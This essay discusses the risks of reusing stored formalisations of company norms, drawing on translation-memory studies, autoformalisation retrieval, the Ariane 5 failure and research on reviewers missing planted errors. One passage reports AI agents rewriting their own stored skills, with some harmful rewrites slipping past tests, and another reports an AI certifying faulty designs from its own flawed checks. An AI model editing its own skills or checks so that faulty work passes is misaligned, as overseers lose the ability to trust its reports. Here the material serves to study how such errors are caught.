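Translation research has studied how people edit suggestions of this kind. In *Productivity and quality in MT post-editing* (2009), Guerberof had eight professional translators translate 791 words of English software help into Spanish. About a third of the text came with stored translations from 80–90% matches, a third with machine translation and a third with no suggestion. The translators did not know where the suggestions came from.

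The finished texts contained 65 errors in the part with fuzzy matches, 34 in the part with machine translation and 27 in the part with no suggestion. Every translator made more errors with the matches than in either other part, although the matches initially needed slightly fewer corrections than the machine translation (22 against 27). Just over half of the 65 were accuracy errors, such as leaving in text that was not in the new source. Guerberof suggests that the stored translations read so naturally that translators checked them less against the source, whereas mistakes in the machine translation were easy to see.

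The larger study that followed did not confirm the overall difference. Guerberof Arenas (2012), in *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories*, tested 24 translators with matches of 85–94%, and three reviewers marked all the work. The error counts below add up all three reviewers' marks, so one mistake can be counted up to three times.

| | Fuzzy matches | Machine translation | No suggestion |
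|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the source text | 618 | 757 | 749 |
| All errors | 542 | 576 | 948 |
| Accuracy errors | 125 | 82 | 104 |
| Language and style errors | 158 | 273 | 547 |

Translators made significantly fewer errors with fuzzy matches or machine translation than without a suggestion, and total errors did not differ statistically significantly between the two kinds of suggestion. Guerberof Arenas lists many possible reasons for the change from the first study, including more translators, a different text and clearer instructions to follow the source. In the first study, the researcher had also judged all the translations alone.

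Accuracy errors were still most common in the fuzzy matches, where they were nearly twice as frequent per word of source text as in machine translation. However, one of the three reviewers counted the same number of accuracy errors in both.

In one example from the study, the new source sentence referred to "PDF printing", but the stored translation came from a sentence about "DHTML printing". Some of the finished translations still had "DHTML".

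Accuracy errors matter most in a store of norms, because style doesn't affect what a policy engine does. But Guerberof's comparison with machine translation may no longer hold. Machine translation engines of that time made obvious grammatical mistakes, whereas a current language model's formalisation usually looks as tidy as one from the store. The translators' tool also didn't highlight differences between the new source and the old one. An engineer would probably miss "even with" less often if it were marked in colour.

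### Repairing matches automatically

Software can also do the editing. Ortega, Sánchez-Martínez and Forcada, in *Fuzzy-match repair using black-box machine translation systems* (2016), take the new sentence "Bill found out about the fraud" and a stored sentence, "Gina found out about the news", with its Spanish translation "Gina se enteró de las noticias". Their program works as follows:

1. It aligns the two English sentences and marks the words that differ.
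2. It takes short phrases around those words, such as "Gina found out" and "Bill found out", and sends them to a machine translation system.
3. If the translation of the old phrase appears in the stored Spanish, the program can replace it with the translation of the new phrase.
4. It tries the compatible combinations of replacements and produces a list of candidates.

One candidate is the correct "Bill se enteró de la estafa". The surrounding words affect the result. When the system translates "Gina found" on its own, it produces "Gina encontró", meaning that she located something. That phrase does not appear in the stored translation, so the program makes no replacement there.

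In tests on three language pairs, the best candidate was closer to a human translation than either the unrepaired match or a full machine translation. Ortega and colleagues picked the best candidate by comparing the candidates with the human translation, which would not exist in real use, so the result shows the best the method could do.

A program that repaired formalisations this way would change only the parts where the two norms differ. If both norms contain "outside the company", it would leave the faulty `External` in place. The method relies on the stored translation being right wherever the source texts agree.

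Bulté and Tezcan gave the whole task to a neural translation model. They trained it on source sentences joined to the stored translation of the best match, or of several matches, with a marker between them. For English to Dutch, the model's score for overlap with human translations rose from 51.5 to 58.9 out of 100.

A later study of a similar system, *Evaluating the Impact of Integrating Similar Translations into Neural Machine Translation* (2022), found that such scores can mislead. The system that received matches scored better than the ordinary system on all seven automatic measures, but when two trained annotators checked 300 sentences, they found 199 errors in each system's output.

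| | Ordinary system | System with matches |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 199 | 199 |
| Fluency errors | 89 | 71 |
| Accuracy errors | 110 | 128 |
| Of these, added content | 8 | 25 |

The system with matches produced better Dutch but more often added things that were not in the source, some of which probably came from the stored translations. Its output included 36.5% of the words in the best match that had no counterpart in the new sentence, compared with 31.9% for the ordinary system, which never received the match. The share rose to 45.8% when the match scored 90% or more.

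Not every addition was a real mistake. The annotators judged sentences out of context, and about a fifth of the accuracy errors they marked also appeared in the human reference translations. Still, the texts were mostly legal, and a stray phrase in a formalised norm could add an unintended condition or exception.

### Retrieval in autoformalisation

Current systems for formalising mathematics search mainly for definitions and related theorems. The method of Zhang and colleagues splits a statement into single concepts. For each concept, it forms a query from a short phrase and a guess at the concept's formal name, then fetches the library entry whose embedding has the highest cosine with that query. They trained the embedding model on statements paired with the definitions they use, so that a high cosine would indicate that the statement needs the definition.

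Even so, on one set of textbook theorems, the search found only about 35% of the definitions used in the reference formalisations, and about 77% of the entries it returned were not among those definitions. Searching with the whole statement at once found 17%.

The results nevertheless helped the language model GPT-4.1, which produced a statement provably equivalent to the reference on its first attempt for 17.4% of the theorems, up from 9.4% without them. On a set of research theorems from a specialised library outside Mathlib, the figure rose from 4.5% to 54.8%. A company's rules probably resemble the second set, because a model won't have the company's own definitions unless someone supplies them. It will therefore also have little basis for detecting a wrong definition.

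*TheoremGraph* (2026) reports a small test on 24 theorems that were new to Mathlib, with the search restricted to the previous version of the library. Retrieval raised the number of correct formalisations from five to eight.

Retrieved material can also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues examined 23 competition problems on which a model succeeded without retrieval but failed with it. In some, the model copied names or structures that did not fit the problem. One problem asked for the expansion of (x + 3)(2x − 6), and the model wrote an undefined capital X instead of the variable x. Lean rejected the result, but it does not detect errors of meaning.

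The *MathForm* pipeline, in which a model decides whether to query Mathlib before it writes a statement, provides some evidence on such hidden errors. To measure the effect of retrieval alone, its developers ran one comparison on three sets of algebra problems with the later rounds of checking and correction turned off. With one language model, retrieval raised the average share of statements that compiled from 27.3% to 32.2%, but the share that also passed a check of meaning rose only from 26.4% to 29.0%.

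The gap between those two shares, which is the share of statements that compile but appear to mean something else, grew from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. With a second model, the gap also grew, but by less. The numbers are small, and a language model judged meaning, so this is weak evidence that retrieval makes unfaithful statements look valid. With both retrieval and the later checks, 49.7% of statements compiled and 48.0% passed both tests.

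Both systems look for an entry that matches the description of a concept. In a store of norms, a query such as "recipient outside the company" would closely match the flawed `External`, because the similarity score does not reflect how the company treats contractors.

### Comparing what the rules permit

Another method compares the actions that two rules forbid. Suppose an action either involves customer data or doesn't, the recipient is either external or not, and the customer has given no consent, spoken consent or written consent. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases. The table applies each version of the customer-data norm to all 12, assuming that every sender is a member of staff and that the system records spoken consent.

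| Version | Text score | Cases forbidden | Cases decided differently from the stored norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored norm | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| "written consent" | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| "not" dropped | 0.92 | 0 | 1 |
| "even with" | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
| "Client information must stay in-house ..." | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |

The paraphrase is now the closest match, but the number of differing cases still does not show how serious a difference is. The versions with "written" and without "not" each differ from the stored norm in one case, but the first forbids more and the second forbids nothing. A tool like Cedar Analysis would report that difference.

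*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) proposes a similarity measure of this kind for arguments. The score depends on how many premises two arguments share, treating logically equivalent premises as the same, and on how much the consequences of their conclusions overlap.

The main drawback is that someone has to formalise the new norm before the comparison can start, even though the search was meant to help with that step. The two formalisations also need a common vocabulary. Unless someone states that `ClientInformation` and `CustomerData` mean the same thing, a solver treats them as unrelated and finds differences wherever they appear.

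Comparing the structure of the formulas takes less computation but is unreliable. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a structural measure that scored two Lean notations for the same type as only 0.143 similar. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test, which tries to prove each statement from the other with a fixed set of proof steps. Its results agree closely with human judgement, but a failed proof does not show that two statements differ. In one case, the test rejected a correct statement about the functions x + 1 and x² + 3. Access policies are usually much simpler than Lean theorems, so a solver is more likely to determine whether two of them are equivalent.

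Comparing a new rule with a stored entry cannot expose a flaw that the new rule copied from that entry. An engineer who drafts the rule before searching the store is therefore more likely to notice the flaw in `External`, but saves less time by reusing the entry.

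## How a correct formalisation becomes wrong in a new context

Reusing a stored formalisation can be a mistake even when the new norm has exactly the same wording as the stored one, because what a sentence forbids depends partly on things outside the sentence. The mistake is easy to miss because the search shows a 100% match and there seems to be nothing to edit. The stored formalisation may also be faithful and have run for years without trouble.

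multifarious' *Understanding a 100% match* (2013), a post on a blog about translation software, gives a small example. The sentence "The Project Manager works on location 3-days a week" appears under the heading "Rules for James", and its German translation calls the manager "der Projektmanager", a man. In another document the same sentence appears under "Rules for Sally", where the German needs "die Projektmanagerin". The stored translation is correct, the match is exact, and the result is wrong.

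### From a software firm to a hospital

The company in the earlier example defined `External` incorrectly from the start, because its privacy policy treats contractors as outsiders. Another company, a software firm, has the same norm and formula, but its policy counts contractors as staff. It gives a company address to every employee and contractor and to nobody else. An address therefore belongs to a domain on the firm's list exactly when its holder is inside the company, so the formula is faithful.

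A private hospital later adopts the norm word for word, with a note that "customer" includes patients. Its engineers find the firm's entry, copy the formula and fill in the hospital's e-mail domains. An outside agency does the hospital's billing, and its workers handle patient records using hospital e-mail addresses. Suppose the local law on health records counts these workers as outside recipients, so staff need a patient's consent before sending them a record.

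In both places, an employee then e-mails a customer's file to a contractor who has a company address, and the system has no record of consent.

| | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| `CustomerData(a)` | true | true |
| `External(recipient(a))` | false | false |
| `ConsentRecorded(a)` | false | false |
| What the formula does | allows the message | allows the message |
| Is the contractor really an outsider? | no | yes |
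| Is the message lawful? | yes | no |

At the hospital, the formula allows a message that the norm forbids, so it has become unsound without anyone editing the rule.

Repeating the checks from the first approval would not help much, because the copy would pass both a back-translation and a solver comparison with the original. The solver would need to compare the copy with a separately written definition, such as one based on the hospital's employment records.

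### Exceptions, missing data, other laws and amendments

An exception in another clause can make the same formula too strict. For example, the hospital's policy might let staff send a record to another hospital's emergency department when the patient is unconscious. The software firm's policy had no such clause, so the rule copied from it would block the message.

An engineer who notices this might add a rule that allows emergency messages, but that would change nothing in a system like the one Palumbo and colleagues built, where a prohibition overrides a permission, as in Cedar. The engineer has to add `not Emergency(a)` to the copied `Deny` rule instead. If no rule allows or denies an action, the policy engine applies the deployment's own default. The customer-data entry contains no `Allow` rule, so it relies on that default to let messages through. If the default is to refuse, the system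 would also block harmless messages unless another rule allowed them.

Missing data can make a copied rule too strict or too lax. Datalog, the language that Palumbo and colleagues use, treats a fact as false unless the system holds it or can derive it. The software firm labels every file that contains customer data. If the hospital's scanned referral letters arrive without labels, `CustomerData` is false for them and the rule lets staff send them to anyone. Missing consent records have the opposite effect, because the rule contains `not ConsentRecorded(a)`. When patients sign paper forms that nobody enters into the system, the rule blocks messages they have agreed to. Staff will probably report these blocked messages but not the letters that the rule wrongly allows.

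Palumbo and colleagues guarantee correct enforcement only if the facts supplied to the policy describe events faithfully. An engineer who copies a formula from the store does not get the labelling software that supplied those facts.

Some norms refer to a law without quoting it. A British supermarket can formalise "Do not sell alcohol to anyone under the legal age" as a ban on sales when `age(buyer) < 18`. In the United States, where the limit is 21, the same formula allows sales to buyers aged 18 to 20. The supermarket's own documents might be identical in both countries, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

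A law or policy can also change after a formalisation is approved. If an amendment rewrites the norm itself, the stored wording no longer matches exactly, and the engineer sees a lower score. An amendment that changes only a definition doesn't lower the score. Suppose the software firm decides in June that contractors are outsiders after all, and changes the definition in its policy. The sentence about customer data stays the same, so the entry approved in January still comes up as a 100% match, even though its formula is wrong for messages sent since the change. The formula remains right for messages sent before June, and an auditor may need it to check them, so the entry should give the dates between which the formula was valid.

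### Storing texts one sentence at a time

Translation memories lose context because they store a text in pieces. In *Computer-aided translation as a distributed cognitive task*, Dragsted observed six professional translators and six students. Dragsted argues that translators do not naturally think in full sentences, and that software presenting one sentence at a time creates "an unnaturally strong focus on the sentence".

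Moorkens's thesis collects similar complaints from other researchers and translators. One called the results "sentence salad", because sentences written in different styles end up side by side. Another described "peep-hole translations", in which translators use a spare, technical style and avoid pronouns. Avoiding pronouns makes a sentence easier to reuse, because a pronoun's meaning usually depends on an earlier sentence. People who write norms could similarly replace "outside the company" with "to anyone the company does not employ", though their policies would get longer.

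Short segments depend most on their context. Moorkens, in *Translation Memories guarantee consistency*, reports that the English word "Selecting" had eleven translations in one Japanese translation memory. One meant just "selection", and the other ten named what the user was selecting, such as a polygon, an ellipse or a male screw. Any of the eleven would be an exact match the next time "Selecting" came up.

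Guyon (2012), writing for the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, found at least three French equivalents of "corporate software" on federal websites. Guyon notes that a translator may have to read more than ten times as many words as a title or other short phrase contains to translate it correctly. Long sentences mostly supply their own context, but this is less true of norms, because even a long norm may use terms that its drafters defined elsewhere.

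Moorkens cites the translation scholar Lynne Bowker's warning that correct translations can also become inaccurate as terminology changes. One translator Moorkens interviewed had seen a translation memory still offer the old terms after a client updated its glossary. Eight of the 13 people interviewed said that many exact matches were wrong. This is the impression of a small group, and some of those matches may have been wrong when first saved. But it suggests that identical wording is a weak guarantee of correctness even in translation, where an outdated term usually does less harm than an outdated rule.

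### Matching the neighbouring sentences

Makers of translation software have tried to recover some of the lost context. The patent application *In-context exact (ice) matching* (2010) gives the commercial motive, calling it "grossly inefficient" that translators had to validate every exact match even when only a few words of a document had changed.

The solution was *context matching*, which compares a segment's surroundings as well as its text. The help page *Match rates from translation memories and LiveDocs corpora* defines the scores used in memoQ, a translation program. A match gets 100% if the text is the same but the context is different or unknown, and 101% if the previous and next segments are also the same as when the translator saved the translation. In tables and other structured documents, the program can compare an identifying label instead of the neighbouring segments.

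Context matching would handle the James and Sally example, because the heading is the segment just before the sentence. Phrase's *Translation Memories (TMS)* uses a very similar example, in which Czech has different words for a male and a female project manager. DeepL's *Cut down on post-editing time with AI-powered translation memory* advertises that such matches remove the need for human review.

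Guyon gives a good reason to doubt that. If a text discusses one person's job for 25 pages and an editor adds a sentence at the start giving the person's gender, the translator may have to change passages throughout the text. But by memoQ's definition, the new sentence changes the neighbours of only two segments, those immediately before and after it. All the other segments keep their 101% match, including those whose translations are now wrong.

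A norm can easily be ten pages away from the definition it depends on. If the hospital copied the software firm's whole chapter on customer data and changed only the definitions at the front, the norm would still get a context match. The method can also raise false alarms, because a norm would lose the extra point if it were given a new heading, even if its meaning stayed the same.

For norms, it makes more sense to compare the definitions and exceptions that a sentence relies on, wherever they appear. A program could look up each defined term and report any whose definition had changed, which would catch the software firm's amendment in June. But some context is not in any document. Suppose two companies have identical policies that treat contractors as outsiders, but only one gives contractors company email addresses. The domain test fails at that company and works at the other, and no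 comparison of their policies could show the difference.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

In a well-documented failure of this kind, engineers working on rocket software reused something that had worked but did not check an assumption behind it. The case concerns engineering requirements rather than norms.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the failure to navigation software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4:

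1. One part of the software aligned the navigation sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart quickly if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.
2. This part calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767.
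3. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number went over it.
4. Nothing in the code handled the error, so the navigation computer shut down. The back-up computer, which ran the same software, had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason.

The developers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners agreed to this, but the code did not record the reason. The Board concluded that the volume of documentation had effectively, though unintentionally, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation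 unit's specification.

The velocity assumption resembles the software firm's assumption that everyone with a company address is an insider. Both were true where people first relied on them, and neither appeared in the material a later user would consult. The comparison has limits, since engineers can calculate a rocket's velocity in advance, while people may disagree about who is an outsider. The rocket's failure was also obvious, unlike the hospital's.

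### Writing the assumptions into the entry

The Board criticised the specification for not stating the limits on where the navigation unit could safely be used. It wrote that such a statement would have revealed that the unit did not suit Ariane 5's trajectory. It recommended that engineers identify every assumption the flight software implicitly makes about the values it receives, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment.

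The same remedy would work for a store of norms if each entry listed its assumptions as conditions for reuse. The software firm's entry might include these:

```
Reuse this formalisation only if:
- everyone with a company address counts as inside the company
- every message that contains customer data has a label
- the system records all consent, including consent on paper
- no other clause makes an exception for some messages
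- the policy's definitions are still those of 10 January
- the system allows a message unless a rule blocks it
```

Software can help check several of these conditions. The hospital could compare its e-mail accounts with its payroll, which would identify the billing agency's workers and prompt someone to ask whether they count as insiders. A program could also compare the dates of the definitions. A person would probably have to read the policy to look for exceptions. If a condition fails, the engineer has to change the formula or write a new one, even for an exact match.

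This remedy is weak because people can only write down assumptions they notice. At the software firm, nobody has any reason to distinguish contractors from other staff when they send data. So the engineer who defined `External` might never think of the condition about company addresses, though it would be obvious to anyone who knew the hospital.

Ariane 5 is mixed evidence on this point. The developers had discussed the velocity variable, so they could have recorded their belief that it would stay within the limit. But the Board also found that they had not fully understood what values it might take after lift-off, so any condition they wrote might have been too vague to help, or wrong. The reviewers had not realised what could happen if the alignment software kept running during flight, so they could not have written a condition to prevent it.

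Tests with data from the new setting can expose unnoticed assumptions. After the accident, simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault before launch. The project had planned to include the real navigation units in its full flight simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it already considered the units fully qualified.

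The hospital could run a similar test before adopting the formula. A privacy officer would mark a few hundred recent messages as lawful or unlawful, and the engineers would check whether the formula classified them the same way. If the sample included records sent to the billing agency without consent, the flaw would show up even if nobody had thought about e-mail addresses. The test would take some of the time the hospital hoped to save by reusing the entry, and it could easily miss rare events such as emergency transfers.

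## How reviewers treat suggestions that were approved before

A list of assumptions or a test on new data helps only if the person approving the reuse takes it seriously. That person has a reason to be less careful than the first approver, because a colleague has already accepted the formalisation. Nobody appears to have measured how much this matters for formalised norms. Translation researchers have studied the same problem by planting errors in translation memories and counting how many the translators catch.

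### Translation memories with planted errors

In a 2005 pilot study, the translation scholar Lynne Bowker gave three groups of students 40 minutes to translate the same short text. The first group had no translation memory, the second had a good one, and the third had one with errors that Bowker had secretly planted. *Can you trust a TM?* (Ford, 2016) reports that both groups with a memory worked faster than the group without one, which translated relatively well. The third group's translations were worse because the students missed some of the planted errors. Bowker concluded that translators under time pressure are not critical enough of the memory's suggestions.

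In *Quantifying the Influence of MT Output in the Translators' Performance*, Zampieri and Vela (2014) timed 15 student translators, who took an average of 2 minutes 22 seconds per segment without a translation memory. They were 29% faster with one memory and 53% faster with another that supplied more exact matches. The students did the three tasks in that order, so practice probably explains some of the gain. Checking every match thoroughly could easily use up the time saved.

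Ford repeated the third group's task with more people. Sixty master's students at University College London submitted valid translations, into 14 languages in all. Thirty professionals in Saudi Arabia, working in pairs, produced 15 translations into Arabic. The text had 14 sentences about ways of buying Microsoft Office, and participants had no time limit.

To plant the same errors in every language, Ford altered the stored English sentences and left their translations unchanged. For example, Ford deleted "not" from a stored English sentence containing "are not automatically updated", but the stored translation kept the negation. The text to be translated contained the altered sentence, so the program offered the stored translation as a 100% match, although it meant the opposite.

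| Sentences in the text | Correct response | Students who did this | Professional pairs who did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct exact matches | Leave unchanged | 72% | 97% |
| 5 false exact matches | Correct | 60% | 40% |
| 3 fuzzy matches | Edit | 53% | 76% |
| 2 new sentences | Translate | 100% | 80% |

The percentages appear to be averages over the sentences of each kind. Students changed 28% of the correct matches, but these changes were mostly not mistakes, since Ford judged that they generally improved the wording.

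The professionals edited most of the fuzzy matches but left most of the false exact matches alone. Perhaps they used the match score to decide where to look. The students' results fit that explanation less well, because they missed nearly half of the fuzzy matches even though their program displayed the differences. Highlighting the words that differ between two norms might therefore help less than expected.

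Ford warns that the sample was too small for statistical significance. The professionals had learned to use a translation memory only the day before, and they used a different program from the students. Some told Ford that they had noticed errors and left them, or that quality didn't matter because it was only a training exercise. Three of the 15 pairs didn't translate the new sentences. The 40% may therefore reflect motivation as much as attention.

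A smaller pilot by Carlota Ribas López in 2007 used four professionals, each with more than three years' experience. They knew that others would reuse the memory, but they still missed some of the planted errors, and only one reported that the memory contained any.

### Why people check exact matches less carefully

The label "100% match" describes the source text, but it is easy to read as a score for the translation's quality. Translators also have some reason to trust high match scores. Moorkens and Way (2016), in *Comparing Translator Acceptability of TM and SMT Outputs*, asked seven translators to rate German suggestions without showing them where the suggestions came from or their match scores. For the 30 suggestions from a translation memory, the ratings rose with the hidden match scores (correlation 0.84).

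Match scores save effort by showing people where they can check less carefully. In an earlier study that Moorkens and Way cite, translators found machine translation tiring to edit because it came with no such score, so they had to be "constantly vigilant". But a score based on the source text cannot show that the stored translation is wrong, and it discourages people from making the check that would reveal the error.

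The label is probably not the only cause, since Guerberof's translators also let accuracy errors through without knowing where their suggestions came from. Teixeira (2014) tested ten professionals with and without this information on display. Errors can also get through without time pressure, since Ford's participants could take as long as they liked.

Reviewers are paid little or nothing to check exact matches, which makes the problem worse because the client bears the consequences of a missed error. Some companies also discourage changes directly. In *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora*, the chief operating officer of a translation company says that exact matches are not always perfect and that she does not lock them, but she tells her translators not to touch them unless absolutely necessary.

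Companies rarely pay engineers for each norm they formalise, but approvers may still have an incentive to accept stored formalisations. Accepting one takes a few minutes and looks efficient, while rejecting it may delay a release or require the approver to write a new one. If a flaw in an accepted formalisation later causes harm, the harm may occur in another department.

Repeated approval can also make an entry look safer than it is. Suppose that each approver independently catches 40% of errors, the rate at which Ford's professionals corrected false exact matches. The chance that an error survives five reviews is then

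0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If later approvers rely on earlier ones, the chance that they all approve a mistake is much higher. In the customer-data example, five approvers who had never read that contractors count as outsiders would all accept the domain test, so their approvals would not be evidence that the test was right.

### How well people judge formal text

Unlike translators, who read both languages, the person approving a formalisation may find the formal version hard to follow, even when it is new and nobody has approved it before. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The rules were meant to keep a software agent safe in a game of capture the flag while letting it complete its task. On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. They did better on valid specifications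 than on invalid ones because they tended to approve what they saw, which Siu and colleagues call "affirmation bias".

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar bias in a larger experiment. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an *assertion* (a line of code stating a property that the function's result must have) written by a language model. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5.

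One function returned the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, though trying those two lists would have exposed the error.

With these rates, approval says little about whether a formalisation is correct. Suppose that one in ten formalisations is wrong, and that approvers accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong formalisations among those they accept is

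(0.1 × 0.51) / (0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.74) ≈ 7.1%.

The review has reduced the error rate only from 10% to about 7%, and it has also rejected a quarter of the correct formalisations.

English explanations did not help overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions were worse than exact ones, and they made people more confident than no explanation did. A short summary attached to a stored entry, such as "blocks messages to outsiders", could do similar harm by leaving out e-mail domains. Programming experience did not predict accuracy, so giving the review to a senior engineer may not help much.

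In a follow-up, ten programmers described their reasoning aloud. They often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which works when an error leaves a visible gap, but the customer-data rule has no such gap. When participants thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked out an example on which it would fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They would have no such reason to try an example on a rule that looks right.

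These programmers judged new assertions about single functions, so the experiment shows how hard formal text is to check, but not what an earlier approval adds to the difficulty. Approving a reused formalisation probably combines the problems of both fields, though no study appears to show how they interact. The percentages could be quite different for an engineer who knows the company's rules and would be held responsible for mistakes.

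A major advantage of formal text over a translation is that a program can run it or try to prove things about it, which finds errors that readers miss. *AuXSpec* describes a system that writes specifications for programs, and also reports a human review of 300 reference problems. Of the 14 problems with errors in the specification itself, it reports only three where reviewers and proof attempts both detected the error. Two errors passed the review and were found only during proof attempts. The review of all 300 problems found a higher rate of errors in the easy ones (9.7%) than in the hard ones (5.5%).

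### Asking for the expected behaviour first

A store could hide its formalisation of a norm until the approver has decided what the norm requires. For example, the approver of the customer-support assistant would see the norm, the company's definitions and a list of cases, and mark each case "allow" or "block". A program would then run the stored formalisation on the same cases.

| Customer's record goes, without consent, to | Approver's answer | Stored rule |
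|---|---|---|
| an employee with a company address | allow | allow |
| a contractor with a company address | block | **allow** |
| a supplier with an outside address | block | block |

A reviewer can see the flaw in the second row without reading the formula, but only if someone has included a contractor among the cases. A program that built the cases from the formula alone would vary whether the address was on the company's list and might never include a contractor. It would be safer to take cases from real messages, as in the hospital's test, with at least one recipient from each type of contract in the employment records.

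None of the experiments described here tests this design on people, but automatic systems provide some indirect evidence. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, studied AI agents that rewrite their own stored "skills", which are reusable instructions and code. A rewrite that helps with one task can break another, so their system runs tests before accepting it. The rate of harmful rewrites getting through was 9% when the tests came from the skill's past use and stayed fixed, compared with 24% when the tests were written with the new version in view. An approver who thinks up test cases while looking at the stored formula may miss errors in a similar way.

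*FCP* (2026) describes a system for checking computer-generated artefacts such as circuit designs, in which two AI models formalise a requirement without seeing each other's work. The system flagged all 161 formalisation faults that the researchers planted. When a single AI wrote the checks and relied on them, 71 of these faults led it to certify a faulty design. Planted faults are a favourable case because nothing in particular would lead a second model to repeat them, whereas it might repeat a natural misreading.

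Some researchers already hide verdicts from human reviewers, but they haven't tested whether this helps. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a reviewer judged whether pairs of test questions had the same meaning, without seeing a program's verdicts. The reviewer disagreed with the program on two of the 50 pairs it had called equivalent. No second group judged the same pairs with the verdicts visible, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers who saw them would have missed the two errors.

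An approver who has to work out the answer independently saves less time through reuse, so a company might reserve this method for norms where a wrong permission would do serious harm.

### Showing what the rule allows and forbids

A less demanding design shows the formula alongside concrete cases and their results. For example, the approver sees that the rule lets an employee send a customer's file to a named contractor, and only has to decide whether that is right.

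Yi and colleagues ran a small test of this idea with 18 graduate students, who judged changes to agents' skills. The students took an average of 95.2 seconds when they saw only the edit, 82.7 seconds when they also saw records of the agent's runs, and 61.4 seconds when they saw generated tests. Agreement also rose, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the judgements were more accurate. Reviewers who see the same tests may agree because they all miss whatever the tests don't cover.

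Kaufman and Murali's results suggest including cases that the approver would not think of, since people rarely look for counterexamples to a rule that seems correct. Showing forbidden and allowed cases in equal detail would also help. A list of only blocked messages would make the customer-data rule look strict, when its flaw is in the messages it allows.

### Planting known errors

A company can test its reviewers the way Bowker and Ford tested translators. It mixes some deliberately faulty formalisations with those awaiting approval and records how many of the faulty ones the reviewers reject. It also needs to count how many correct ones they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every faulty one.

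The catch rate gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 60%. If they find six real errors in the same batch, there were probably about

6 / 0.6 = 10

real errors in all, which means that four got through. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is very uncertain, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

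The translation experiments show that planted errors can reveal careless acceptance, but not whether reviewers who expect them become more careful or just learn to recognise the fakes and go on trusting everything else. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A missing "not" is easier to notice than a wrong definition of an outsider, so a company would do better to plant copies of errors it has found in its own rules. It must also keep planted formalisations out of the store, so that nobody can reuse one that a reviewer accepted by mistake.

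## How errors return to the store and multiply

When the company saves the support assistant's rule, its store holds two entries that use e-mail domains to decide who is an outsider. Suppose the sales department then needs to formalise "Do not share client lists with other firms without the client's permission". A search returns both entries, and the engineer may think two teams arrived at the definition independently, although one copied it from the other. If the engineer reuses the definition and an approver accepts it, the next search can return three entries with the same flaw.

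The evidence on this loop comes from other kinds of store: translation memories, protein databases and the memories of AI agents.

### Duplicates in translation memories

Some copied text is easy to recognise. In one of the Japanese translation memories that Moorkens studied, a translator had typed a note into a translation explaining the choice of a term. The same translation, including the note, later appeared in the memory for a second source sentence that differed from the first by one bracket.

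In *Consistency in Translation Memory Corpora*, Moorkens also found that, among entries whose source text occurred more than once, between 4.3% and 6.3% had inconsistent translations in each of the four memories. One memory switched between a borrowed English word and a native Japanese word for "layer" 41 times. Another had two Japanese verbs for "bind", one meaning "restrict" and the other "relate". Both were in the memory by 22 April 2009, and more entries with "relate" were added on 7 May, when the program was presumably offering "restrict" as an exact match.

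These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. Two different translations can both be right, and context sometimes requires a difference. A wrong translation that everyone reuses unchanged counts as consistent. The figures do show that different versions accumulate when nobody removes them. A translation company's chief operating officer told Moorkens that new team members often replace a suggestion with a version they prefer, and that "there's nothing that stops it" from entering the memory.

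Reviewers usually check a finished translation, but Moorkens's interviewees said that these final edits rarely go back into the translation memory, so the next project starts from the uncorrected version. The same could easily happen with norms. If an engineer repairs `External` in the support assistant after a complaint but does not update the stored entry, the next team will copy the old definition.

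A solver could search a store of formalisations for similar inconsistencies by looking for identical norms whose formulas are not equivalent. This would find a repaired rule stored beside an unrepaired one, but not three copies of the contractor flaw.

### Labels in protein databases

Moorkens's figures do not show whether the share of wrong entries grows over time. Biologists have measured this in protein databases, which grow through similar reuse. Laboratories identify far more proteins than anyone can test, so programs usually look for a similar protein in a database and copy the description of what it does. The new record can then supply the description for another protein.

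Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked the labels of 37 well-studied families of enzymes. In the large NR database, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. The researchers later rechecked a random sample of 111 mislabelled entries. Three had been corrected, one had lost its label, and 107 had not changed.

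About 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence supported. For instance, a program might correctly recognise a protein's broad group but copy the exact function of one member. This is much like copying a complete formalisation because two norms are about the same subject.

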